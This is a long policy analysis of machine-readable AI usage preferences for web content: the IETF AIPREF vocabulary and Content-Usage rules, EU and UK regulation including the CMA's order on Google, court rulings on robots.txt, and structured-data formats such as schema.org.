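Keller and Thomson say that their categories "describe concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid the internal details of systems. This sensible aim fits search and summaries, which anyone can see on a screen. It doesn't fit AI training, because they define training by changes to a model's learned parameters, and nobody outside the company can observe those changes.

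### The Content-Usage rule

The vocabulary gives each category one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define two places where a publisher can put these values. One is a header called `Content-Usage`, which the server sends along with a page. The other is a new line in robots.txt with the same name. Suppose the newspaper with the bridge article writes this file:

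```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/bridge/drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /archive/bridge/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

A crawler first uses the `Disallow` line to decide whether it may fetch a page, then the `Content-Usage` lines to find the publisher's preferences about that page. Both steps use the longest matching path, as in RFC 9309. For `/archive/2019/fair.html`, only the general line matches, so the newspaper refuses AI training and leaves the other uses unknown. For `/archive/bridge/closure.html`, the line with the longer path applies, so the newspaper allows both training and search.

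A page in the drafts folder gets no preference, because the rule covers only pages that a crawler may fetch. If a program ignores robots.txt, as some user-triggered fetchers do, and opens the page anyway, the file contains nothing about how it may use the text. A preference sent in an HTTP header with the page would still reach the program.

Publishers could overlook two more features of the scheme. A newspaper whose robots.txt file already has a separate Googlebot group must repeat its `Content-Usage` lines there, just as it must repeat its path rules. A change to the file applies only after a crawler has read the new version and fetched the page again, so it does not affect copies the crawler has already taken.

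### Two statements about one page

Suppose the newspaper's publishing software adds a header, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, to every page with a photograph from an outside agency. The article about the closure has such a photograph, so an operator that fetches it receives two conflicting statements about training.

Keller and Thomson combine statements one category at a time. If any statement disallows a use, the combined preference is to disallow it. If none does and at least one allows it, the preference is to allow it. Otherwise the preference is unknown.

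| Category | robots.txt | Header | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| AI use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Search | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |

The refusal of training applies even though somebody at the newspaper deliberately opened the bridge folder. The middle row is unknown, so each operator picks its own default for grounding. If the newspaper and the agency had both licensed the page to an AI company for training, the licence would probably override the header.

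The rule reverses the robots.txt convention that `Allow` wins a tie against `Disallow`. If a publisher writes two separate `Content-Usage` lines for the same path, one with `train-ai=n` and the other with `train-ai=y`, the combined result is a refusal. But if the publisher writes `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` on one line, only the last value counts and the operator may train.

When stated preferences conflict, letting the strictest one win protects a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site. It also lets anyone who can attach a statement override other people's permissions, including a company whose software a newspaper uses without checking the default settings. The rule still looks right, because letting a single permission cancel a refusal would be worse for anyone whose work other people republish. But a careless refusal has the same effect as a deliberate one, and an operator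 can't tell which it is.

### Sixteen months of categories

The attachment rules have caused much less argument than the categories, which publishers, AI companies and public-interest groups have disputed since the working group adopted Keller's proposal as its starting draft in May 2025.

| Stage | Training | Use by a finished model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, adopted draft | Covered, with a catch-all for text and data mining | None | None |
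| Summer 2025 | Two categories | "AI use" | Part of AI use |
| October 2025, proposals at Zurich | Making a foundation model | "AI output" | Part of AI output |
| December 2025, version 05 | Making a foundation model | None | Separate category |
| April 2026, version 06 | Models that can generate content | None | Separate category |
| August 2026, version 07 | Models used to generate content | None | Separate, and covers training for search |
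| September 2026, version 08 | As before, without models used only for tasks such as ranking | "AI use" restored | Overrides the other two |

The catch-all category followed the definition of text and data mining in EU copyright law. Its supporters said that generative AI had arrived before anyone could refuse it, and they wanted to be able to refuse the next unexpected use in advance. Its opponents thought it would also shut out legitimate uses that nobody objected to. Keller adds that some participants feared the vocabulary would acquire legal force. In July 2025 the European Commission had published a voluntary code for AI companies, whose signatories promise to follow RFC 9309 and any later version that meets certain conditions. Keller replies, correctly, that the vocabulary is not a later version of RFC 9309. The worry is better founded for the companion document, because Illyes and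 Thomson mark their draft as an update to RFC 9309.

The chairs put version 03 to a last call, a working group's final request for objections, which ran until 18 September 2025 (*Re: WG Last Call*). The draft did not advance, and the group also failed to agree at meetings in Zurich and Montreal that autumn. By the end of the year, the chairs had removed the catch-all and AI output.

### Why search was hard to define

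Publishers had asked for a way to stay in search engines while refusing AI uses of their pages. Companies that run both search engines and AI models answered that ordinary search now depends on AI, so they could not include a site in search if it refused all AI uses, including training. This answer suits the companies, but it has a real basis, because search engines train models to rank pages and can't rank a page properly if they have to keep it out of those models.

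The summer 2025 text defined search by its result, directing people to the original page. But it placed search inside AI use, a category that excluded training, so the search definition did not cover the training that search companies said they needed. At Zurich the group considered an approach from Microsoft that would cover only what a system displays, not what happens inside it. A site could refuse to appear in AI output, or agree to appear only as an excerpt with a link. In minutes that the IETF (2026) published in March, Nottingham said that the AI output approach "seemed promising in Zurich" but had since drawn criticism. One difficulty is that a rule about display leaves a company free to use a page in any way that does not appear in what the system displays.

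The group returned to the subject in Toronto in April 2026, where one dispute was over the word "verbatim". An early text limited search results to verbatim excerpts, which would have ruled out translated snippets and those read aloud by a screen reader. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), 75% of those polled wanted to remove the word. Others warned that the looser wording might allow summaries, so the August version from Keller and Thomson explicitly excludes them.

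That version also settles the dispute about ranking, at least on paper, by letting permission for search cover models trained only for search. The September version adds that permission for search overrides a refusal of AI training. This is a reasonable compromise because a newspaper loses little when its article improves the order of search results. But a publisher has to trust the company to keep the ranking model separate from its other models, and the charter doesn't allow AIPREF to specify a way to check this.

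### Why summaries were harder

Search companies and publishers both want search to continue, but they want different things from summaries. At the Toronto meeting, participants who wanted a category for grounding argued that fetching by AI systems was replacing ordinary search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers' sites. They also complained that some answers damaged their reputations by misattributing or garbling their work, as with "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sources.

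The opposing argument is more about publishing than AI. One participant thought that controlling what people do with information after it is published conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Copyright has traditionally not let a newspaper forbid a reader to summarise an article for a friend. Keller reports that AI developers raised this point, as did public-interest groups concerned about users' rights and freedom of expression.

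The comparison with a friend is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot can summarise the same article for a million people who might otherwise have visited the site. But the publishers' position also has a problem. If the newspaper refuses AI use, it refuses both a competitor's news digest and a blind reader's assistant, perhaps even when the reader has pasted in the link. One suggestion in Toronto was to let publishers allow summaries on condition that they include attribution and a link, but the draft's yes-or-no values cannot express that condition.

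Even the definition of training, the least disputed category, has changed repeatedly. Participants at the Toronto meeting chose between a definition limited to models with generative abilities or purposes and a broader one for AI models in general. A poll showed a strong preference for the broader text, because a developer could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. The text that Keller and Thomson published on 27 April nevertheless covered only models that can generate content, and the September text is narrower still. According to the minutes, such decisions are subject to confirmation on the mailing list, so a poll at a meeting does not settle them.

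The editors also dropped a passage about the public interest. The April draft acknowledged that some considerations might take precedence over a publisher's preference. Several participants had wanted to go further and list examples, such as academic research and accessibility, so that cautious libraries and universities wouldn't treat every refusal as binding. Another objected that the group had no mandate to create exceptions. The August text takes no position on when anyone should follow a preference, which avoided the dispute but gave those institutions no reassurance.

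### Missed dates

The charter originally set a deadline of August 2025 for sending both documents to the Internet Engineering Steering Group for publication. The history page of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that, five days after the last call ended, the responsible area director moved the deadline to August 2026. Neither document met the new date. At a 25-minute session in March 2026, Nottingham had told the group that it made progress at its special meetings but little between them, and the chairs had lowered their aim to a "Minimum Viable Product".

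The October 2025 version of the attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026 without a replacement. 日高 (2026), in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*, a Japanese guide to the two drafts, dates the draft's renewal to 19 August. Expiry has no legal effect, and the editors could renew the text at any time, but anyone who looked up the rule that summer found a document marked "Expired".

Keller and Thomson published version 08 of the vocabulary on 14 September. The level of agreement varies by topic, although the draft's opening notice disclaims consensus on everything in it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group is close to settling AI training, has provisionally agreed on most of the search definition, and is still arguing over AI use. Cooper chaired the IETF until 2021 and now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy.

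The IETF held its 127th meeting from 14 to 20 November 2026. On 28 November, version 08 was still the current text and still had the same notice at the top.

### Who takes part

Cooper writes that people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have been active in the group, while OpenAI has contributed very little. Publishers also take part, including a BBC employee who replied to the September 2025 last call. Participants formally speak as individuals, but a large company can pay someone to follow every thread and attend meetings in London, Zurich, Montreal and Toronto within ten months, which a regional newspaper almost certainly can't afford, even though the IETF allows remote participation.

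RFC 8890 puts end users first, but they are the hardest group to find in the debate over AI preferences. The newsletter writer digitalmedusa argues in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that the debate neglects them, along with small and open-source developers. *Missing Notes* also argues that a broad refusal could block summaries, translations and assistants that people depend on to reach knowledge. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, Noble (2026) defends automated access because it helps people find, preserve and analyse public information. These people also have little weight in a dispute between publishers and AI companies.

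Readers have advocates in AIPREF. Participants in Toronto raised accessibility, research and archiving, and the poll on "verbatim" supported their position. But these advocates chose themselves, so they represent readers only weakly. AIPREF turns nobody away, which is more than Cloudflare offers, yet it hears from far from everyone the rule would affect.

### Deadlock and its causes

Critics of the standards route can argue that it is slow. Koster's robots.txt went from a proposal to widespread support in about four months, while AIPREF has spent almost two years on three definitions. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* observes that the group's slow progress shifted activity to Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing. W3C's Do Not Track project, which tried to agree on a signal against online tracking, ended without a standard after years of similar argument.

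Defenders of the IETF process reply that the disagreement is real and that a quick format would only hide it. One company can define "search" quickly, but publishers and search engines will then interpret the word differently and discover the difference in court. AIPREF's progress mostly supports this argument. If slow procedure were the main obstacle, every category would have stalled equally, but the group has come closest to agreement on training and is stuck on AI use, where the most money and the broadest principles are at stake.

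Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed a training opt-out in October that fits the same pattern, and four large companies plan to support it. It borrows AIPREF's definition of AI training and leaves out search and grounding. Cooper finds the omission of search notable because the supporters include the two companies that run nearly all web search. The informal format was quick to produce because the working group had already done most of the work on the definition it borrows. Although this doesn't show that the IETF's process is good at finishing definitions, it does suggest that the process is useful for developing them.

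Disagreement explains only part of the delay. The working group could have kept the attachment draft from expiring without agreeing on what "AI use" means, and the lull between meetings is a failure of organisation.

Deadlock also doesn't hurt both sides equally, which is a deeper problem for the defenders' reply. In the bargaining game described earlier, each side would rather accept the other's format than have none, so each has a reason to compromise. Suppose instead that the present situation is worth 3 to a search company, which can already summarise the newspaper's articles, and 1 to the newspaper. A standard that let publishers refuse summaries might be worth 2 to each. The newspaper would gain from it, but the search company would lose, so the company has good reason to prolong the discussion. The chairs could declare rough consensus over its objections, as IETF rules permit, but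 the company could then decline to adopt the standard.

The participants know this, and some have tried to argue about it. The March minutes mention a concern that sites refusing AI training would drop out of search results, which some people called an imbalance of power. By November, questions about competition law had become frequent enough for the chairs to step in. On 25 November, Nottingham (2026) told the mailing list in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* that AIPREF is the wrong place to analyse the law, accuse companies of anticompetitive conduct or argue about the structure of the market. Participants may state briefly that competition law keeps them out of a discussion, and may take concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The chairs will treat sustained argument on the subject as disruptive and moderate it.

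They probably had no good alternative. A group of engineers can't judge whether a search company is abusing its position, and would finish nothing if it tried. But publishers ask for a separate search category largely because they can't afford to leave the dominant search engine, so AIPREF now has to define the category without discussing the main reason people want it.

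## The case for regulators: binding rules in the EU, the UK and the US courts

Competition authorities routinely deal with market power, which AIPREF's chairs asked participants to stop arguing about. They can demand a company's internal records, order changes to a product, and fine the company if it refuses. Courts can award damages, and legislators can give publishers a legal right to refuse. People who want regulators to set the rules believe publishers need this help because an operator that profits from ignoring requests will ignore them even if they are well written.

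A regulator could add inspections and penalties. Under the inequality from the bridge example, an operator that gains 1 by ignoring the newspaper's request will honour it once *p* × *F*, the chance of detection times the penalty, exceeds 1. Outsiders can rarely see what goes into a model. If they detect one breach in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 100. An inspector with access to the company's records might detect half of all breaches, in which case a penalty just over 2 would be enough. AIPREF can't inspect or penalise operators, because its charter rules out auditing and enforcement.

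Publishers' associations are the largest group behind this view. The News Media Association in Britain, the News Media Alliance in the United States and the European Publishers Council all asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for tougher rules on Google than it had first proposed. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that publishers would lose too much by leaving Google's index, so Google sets the terms on which it uses their work. Radsch directs a media centre at the Open Markets Institute, a US think tank that campaigns against monopolies.

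Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that an opt-out, a rule that allows a use unless the publisher has said no, would be ineffective, and they proposed compulsory licensing instead. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), they said Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined an existing EU right for publishers to refuse or demand a fee.

### When refusing costs more than it saves

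The threat of being blocked gives search engines a reason to behave well, but a single newspaper cannot credibly threaten to block Google. Suppose searches bring the newspaper 100 visits a day and AI Overviews cut this to 60. Blocking Googlebot would keep its articles out of the Overviews, but the newspaper would also lose the remaining 60 visits.

The fall in this example matches the result of an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which Radsch describes. They paid 1,065 American adults to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid AI Overviews from one randomly chosen group, sent a second group to AI Mode (Google's chatbot version of search), and left Google unchanged for the rest. On searches where Google would show an Overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't. Clicks on adverts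 stayed the same.

Links inside the Overviews received about 7% of the remaining clicks, or 0.026 per search, shared among all the sites that Google cited. If the newspaper alone withdraws, it loses its part of those clicks. Google can still build a summary from other sites, so websites don't regain the 0.25 clicks they lose to an Overview. Those clicks would return only if so many publishers withdrew together that Google had little left to summarise, so Radsch expects little from a remedy that lets publishers opt out one at a time.

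Agarwal and Sen didn't test that prediction directly, because they hid whole Overviews instead of removing individual sites from them. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports that a site that did withdraw may have gained clicks on its ordinary listings, which would offset part of the loss. But one site is weak evidence, and a publisher that gets a fifth of its clicks from these features risks a large loss if it withdraws to find out.

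Google writes in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI features have made people more satisfied with Search and that they search more often. Agarwal and Sen, however, found no difference in the number of searches or in how users rated them. Their study covered two weeks on desktop computers, which may be too short to reveal a change in habits, but Google's post gives no method.

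### A right of refusal in EU copyright law

The EU has gone furthest in giving legal force to a rights holder's refusal. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of text or data to extract information, and it usually involves copying works, which copyright restricts. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) permits this copying for any purpose if the person doing it has lawful access to the works. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the exception lets AI developers train on other people's content unless the rights holders have opted out in a machine-readable format.

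Keller and Thomson's vocabulary leaves open what it means when a publisher states no preference, but EU law settles it. An AI company may copy the newspaper's bridge article for training unless the newspaper has reserved its rights, in which case the company needs a licence. Law360 quotes the EU's AI Act as stating that developers then "need to obtain an authorization from rights holders". A university could copy the article either way, because Article 3 of the directive has a separate exception for scientific research that publishers cannot opt out of.

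Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Inside Privacy's *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions* explains that the policy must include identifying and respecting rights holders' refusals, called reservations, under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The Act sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

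Companies can sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice to show how they meet this duty. Under Measure 1.3 of the code, signatories commit to following RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable formats. RFC 9309 describes robots.txt rules as requests, but following them is part of how signatories comply with a binding law.

The code also has the same limits as the file. Because RFC 9309 covers only fetching, the newspaper has to refuse each training crawler by name. A crawler it hasn't heard of falls under the asterisk group, which also applies to search engines the newspaper wants to admit. A signatory can therefore follow the file exactly and still train on an article whose publisher objects.

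This is one reason the European Commission has been looking for other formats. Giuseppe Abbamonte, the Commission's head of media policy, called the lack of a recognised format "the primary hurdle" to making the opt-out work, according to Lexis+. On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which formats AI companies should have to respect. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission asked how feasible and widely used each candidate was, and invited publishers and AI companies to workshops to try to agree on a list. The Commission plans to review that list at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

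The consultation did not produce the list. CMS, another law firm, describes the next stage as more discussion between the interested groups. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary of the results by the picture agency association CEPIC, also treats the list as something the Commission still wants to identify.

### Two Hamburg courts and one photograph

Robert Kneschke's case against LAION shows how much depends on the format in which a website states its restrictions. LAION, a German nonprofit, built a public dataset of links to billions of images, paired with descriptions. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms barred automated programs, but did so in ordinary prose.

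The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because LAION had copied the photograph for scientific research. That was enough to decide the case, but the judges added that ordinary prose might well count as machine-readable, since AI systems could understand it.

In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, but took a stricter view of the format of a reservation. According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, it held that automated systems must be able to find, interpret and apply a reservation reliably. Kneschke hadn't shown that software could do this with the agency's terms in 2021. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

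The appeal ruling makes it risky for the newspaper to rely on a sentence on its terms page to refuse training. A line in robots.txt is safer because crawler developers already have software to read it. The stricter test is practical because a company that crawls millions of sites can't have a lawyer read each one's terms. But it fits the technology of 2021 better than that of 2026. A company whose model can summarise a contract will have trouble arguing that its software can't understand "no AI training", although it could still argue that the software can't reliably find the right page on every site.

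The research exception also applies regardless of the format in which a refusal is written. Even a perfectly readable refusal would not have bound LAION while it worked as a research organisation, and commercial developers later trained image generators on its dataset. Those developers would need their own legal basis for copying the pictures, but a photographer would have to discover the copying before challenging it.

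### From consultation to order in the UK

The UK approached the problem through competition law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has lasting power over an important digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules for that company alone. It must first state what each rule is for, judge whether the rule would work, and check that the burden is proportionate.

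The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 28 January 2026 it proposed a requirement on publishers' content. Google replied the same day, in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search. The CMA held online roundtables in February, according to its *Google's general search and search advertising services*. In March Google announced that it was developing the opt-out, and the CMA imposed the final requirement on 3 June.

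Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI. It may not lower a site's position in ordinary results for withholding pages, or get around the refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. Google must also publish clear explanations of how its generative AI uses publishers' pages, give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to attribute that content accurately, with a clear way to reach it.

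Publishers won some arguments in the consultation and lost others. "Fine-tuning" in the table means further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

| What publishers asked for | Google's objection | The CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A choice for each page or directory | It would mean constant recrawling and confuse users | Yes, with nine months to build the page-level choice |
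| Control over fine-tuning of the models behind AI search features | It could make ranking less accurate | Yes, but Google need not remove content already in a model |
| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | The two are merging into one product | No, too complicated for the likely benefit |
| Separate choices for training and grounding outside Search | Publishers could keep the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible | No evidence that it was necessary |
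| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Extreme and disruptive | No, better controls would cost less |
| An independent audit at the start | Inefficient and disproportionate | No, but the CMA can order one later |

If Google used separate crawlers for search and AI, a newspaper could block the AI crawler with a firewall instead of relying on Google's good faith. The CMA accepted that this could be as effective as better controls, but rejected it mainly on cost, partly because Googlebot already accounts for about half of all web crawling and a second crawler on that scale would burden billions of sites.

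The CMA also observed that Google could still pass pages from its search systems to its AI systems after fetching them, so officials would have to inspect those systems under either remedy. This is a good argument that separate crawlers would still need oversight, but it is less convincing as an argument against requiring them, because publishers would gain at least one check they could make themselves.

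Publishers get supervision by the CMA in place of that check. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year, and normally once a year after that. The CMA can demand more information, bring in outside experts or open an investigation, and the 2024 Act lets it fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### One switch in Google's own tool

Google carried out the central part of the order with a setting in Search Console, its free tool for website owners. Sites are included in the AI features unless their owners opt out. Opting out removes a site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, this generally takes a few days and does not affect the site's place in other results.

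Owners can also register part of a site separately. The newspaper could exclude its whole site, then register `/archive/bridge/` as a separate property and include it. The closest setting above a page in the site's hierarchy applies, much as the longest matching path does in robots.txt. The newspaper can therefore control directories, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages.

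The setting does not cover training. To refuse that too, the newspaper has to disallow Google-Extended separately in robots.txt.

| The newspaper's choice | Ordinary search results | Answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Future training of generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes its site in Search Console | Still listed | Refused | Still allowed |
| Refuses Google-Extended in robots.txt | Still listed | Still allowed | Refused |
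| Does both | Still listed | Refused | Refused |

The order gave publishers something AIPREF has not delivered, an effective way to refuse AI summaries and stay in search, but it works only with Google. Any company's crawler can read a public robots.txt file, but only Google can see what the newspaper chose in Search Console, so Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot honour that choice.

The CMA could only require Google to act on answers shown to people in the UK. But Google made the setting available to all websites worldwide on 31 August, after starting tests with some UK sites in June, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

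Many publishers have hesitated to use Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off". Google had shown publishers how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how many visits resulted. The opt-out also covers all the features together, so a publisher that objects to AI Overviews has to give up AI Mode too.

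Google can put publishers that opt out of AI Overviews at a disadvantage without lowering their ranking. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has started placing Top Stories, its panel of current news articles, inside AI Overviews, so publishers that opt out may lose their place in it. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude these publishers from its pilot AI deals. The CMA may have grounds to examine such a threat, because it based its order partly on a power to stop Google from giving publishers incentives to use its AI services alongside Search.

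Google had to give UK publishers click figures by 3 December 2026, when most of the requirement took effect. It began adding them to Search Console around 1 December, according to *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). Appearances in AI search features had risen on every website Wilson-Beales checked, while the share that led to a click had fallen on most. Wilson-Beales warns that these sites are not a fair sample.

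The figures are also biased against opting out. They show a publisher the clicks it would lose, but, as Wilson-Beales points out, they cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. A publisher that relies on them alone will see a definite loss and no benefit. To estimate the benefit, it would have to test the switch, and few publishers want to do that in the weeks before Christmas.

### American courts and a sign on the lawn

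The United States has no equivalent of the EU's machine-readable reservation, so publishers there have tried to apply older laws to robots.txt. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and entertainment sites, sued OpenAI over model training. Its complaint made nine claims (*Opinion and Order*, 2025), including one under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work.

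Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes him calling the file's instructions "merely requests". He also found that OpenAI had not circumvented anything. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), on Barry Sookman's blog, quotes his reasoning that a crawler can reach the page just by disregarding the request.

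Before that ruling, Ziff Davis had asked to add allegations about OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, industry practice, and changes to how GPTBot treated such files. Stein (2025) refused the request in *Opinion & Order*. Evidence that crawler operators commonly respect robots.txt was therefore not enough to make the file a barrier. The ruling is consistent with RFC 9309, under which robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorisation. It does not decide whether the training infringed copyright, which Ziff Davis alleges separately.

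An older decision, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), went partly the other way. A federal court in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as an access control in a case where the Internet Archive's software read the file and blocked access to archived pages. The two cases can be reconciled because the Archive had built its software to obey the file, whereas robots.txt cannot stop a crawler whose operator chooses to ignore it.

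Contract claims have a different difficulty, since a contract needs both sides to agree and it is hard to show that a company agreed to anything when its crawler downloaded a text file. Even claims based on written terms can fail. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, partly because X was using contract law to control copying that federal copyright law already governs.

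Courts have also disagreed about publishers who write no signal. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court found that an author who knew how to stop Google from showing stored copies of his web pages, and chose not to, had implicitly given permission. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court refused to infer permission for a news-clipping service from a missing robots.txt rule. These are all trial-court rulings, which do not bind other judges, so an American publisher's refusal may help as evidence but probably won't win a case alone.

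In the US, Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined in September 2025 to order a publisher opt-out. No publisher had testified, and Radsch quotes the judge's conclusion that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Agarwal and Sen's experiment came too late for that case. The CMA, by contrast, could ask publishers for evidence itself.

### Speed, borders and small publishers

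Critics of regulation often say it is slow, and the EU's record supports them. The directive dates from 2019, but the Commission only began asking which formats should count at the end of 2025. The UK moved faster. The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business in January 2025, the same month that the IETF chartered AIPREF. By December 2026 Google was under a binding order, while AIPREF had two unfinished drafts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIPREF, because the CMA had to deal with only one company and could overrule it.

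New technology can still make an order outdated. Google announced AI agents for Search on 19 May 2026, two weeks before the CMA's decision. To allow for such changes, the CMA defined the controls without listing products, so that they cover new AI features as Google develops them, and promised to monitor how agents change Google's use of publishers' content. It can vary the order later, but it would have to gather evidence and consult again.

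UK and EU rules can have effects beyond their borders. Google offers its switch worldwide, which suggests that one system is easier to maintain than a separate one for Britain, and the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere. But publishers outside the UK have the switch only as long as Google chooses to offer it. Google also complained to the CMA that the rules could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It is right about the restrictions, because the order lets a British newspaper leave Google's summaries but not ChatGPT's.

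That gap exists because the CMA based its reasoning on Google's power over search. A newspaper can use its own firewall to block OpenAI's programs, at least those that identify themselves, without losing its Google listing. Copyright law like the EU's applies to everyone, but it is poorly suited to dealing with what a publisher loses by leaving Google.

Small publishers bear most of the work in any opt-out system. The owner of a village history site has to learn about robots.txt, find the names of the training crawlers, open a Search Console account and keep up with changes. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and others asked the CMA to make Google get consent first. That would protect owners who never look at their settings, but it would also remove many sites whose owners would be glad to appear in AI answers. The CMA left the question of consent to the government's separate work on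 copyright.

The EU's planned list could help small sites see which formats are worth writing. It could also burden small AI developers, who would have to read every format on it. A short list would limit that burden, but a photographer and a newspaper may need different formats. When someone copies a picture to another site, a reservation in robots.txt isn't copied with it. The Commission has therefore also paid for a study of a central registry of refusals. According to Pinsent Masons, the study found that software could recognise registered works even after people reformat or rename them.

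### Rules that borrow a format

Officials could choose a poor technology and make it hard to replace by writing it into law. The Commission and the CMA have tried to avoid this by leaving the technical design to others. The EU's code uses RFC 9309, an IETF standard, and the planned list would include more outside standards. IPTC, the press standards organisation, names several candidates that it has worked on, including a field for photo metadata and the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, which a W3C Community Group wrote. A place on the Commission's list would give that protocol more practical weight in Europe than most W3C Recommendations have.

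Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright* asks the Commission to name only freely available, publicly documented formats. This is a sensible minimum, because otherwise a rights holder could need a private company's permission to exercise a legal right.

The CMA let Google design its own control but required it to be "effective and efficient". Google had warned that building page-level controls would be damaging if the industry then settled on a different standard. The CMA replied in its guidance that it would consider changing the order if an alternative standard emerged. It also requires Google to report any contribution it makes to such standards. If AIPREF agreed on a definition of AI use, the CMA could consider ordering Google to read a publisher's refusal from robots.txt, where other companies could read it too.

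When a regulator may adopt an outside format, a company has good reason to argue over each word of a definition, even if it might have tolerated a loose one in a voluntary file.

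## Why some page-description formats spread: microformats, schema.org and llms.txt

Formats that only describe what is on a page give companies much less to argue about. A newspaper that labels the date of a public meeting wants programs to find it, and a search engine wants to show it, so both gain from using the same format, as in the coordination table for the bridge article.

Publishers and the software that reads their pages have to end up with the same format. People who favour informal specifications expect a well-designed one to win, while people who favour standards bodies expect a standards body's approval to decide which format spreads. Publishers may also use whatever format a large reader, such as Google, rewards. A volunteer community made microformats, W3C made RDFa, search companies made schema.org and a single developer proposed llms.txt, so how widely each has spread offers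 some evidence on all three explanations.

### One meeting, three ways to label it

The newspaper's events page might list a public meeting about the bridge repairs, on 14 January 2027 at 7 pm in the town hall. A person understands this immediately, but a program has to guess which words are the title and which are the place unless the publisher adds labels, known as structured data.

The microformat for events, hCalendar, puts its labels in the `class` attribute, which web designers already use to control how parts of a page look:

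```
<div class="vevent">
  <span class="summary">Bridge repair meeting</span>,
  <time class="dtstart" datetime="2027-01-14T19:00">14 January, 7 pm</time>,
  <span class="location">Town Hall</span>
</div>
```

RDFa has attributes of its own:

```
<div typeof="ical:Vevent">
  <span property="ical:summary">Bridge repair meeting</span>,
  <time property="ical:dtstart" datetime="2027-01-14T19:00">14 January, 7 pm</time>,
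  <span property="ical:location">Town Hall</span>
</div>
```

A publisher using schema.org would probably write a separate block in JSON-LD, a text format for data, which visitors to the page never see:

```
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Event",
  "name": "Bridge repair meeting",
  "startDate": "2027-01-14T19:00",
  "location": { "@type": "Place", "name": "Town Hall" }
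}
</script>
```

The hCalendar and RDFa versions both take words such as `summary` and `dtstart` from iCalendar, the IETF's format for calendar entries. The `ical:` prefix is shorthand for a web address that identifies the vocabulary. It lets publishers combine terms from several vocabularies without mixing up two kinds of "summary", but it also gives them more to learn and mistype.

RDFa is a syntax, so a publisher has to choose a vocabulary to use with it. Schema.org is one such vocabulary, and its terms can be written in either RDFa or JSON-LD, both of which are W3C Recommendations. Publishers today usually write schema.org terms in JSON-LD, although W3C never approved the schema.org vocabulary.

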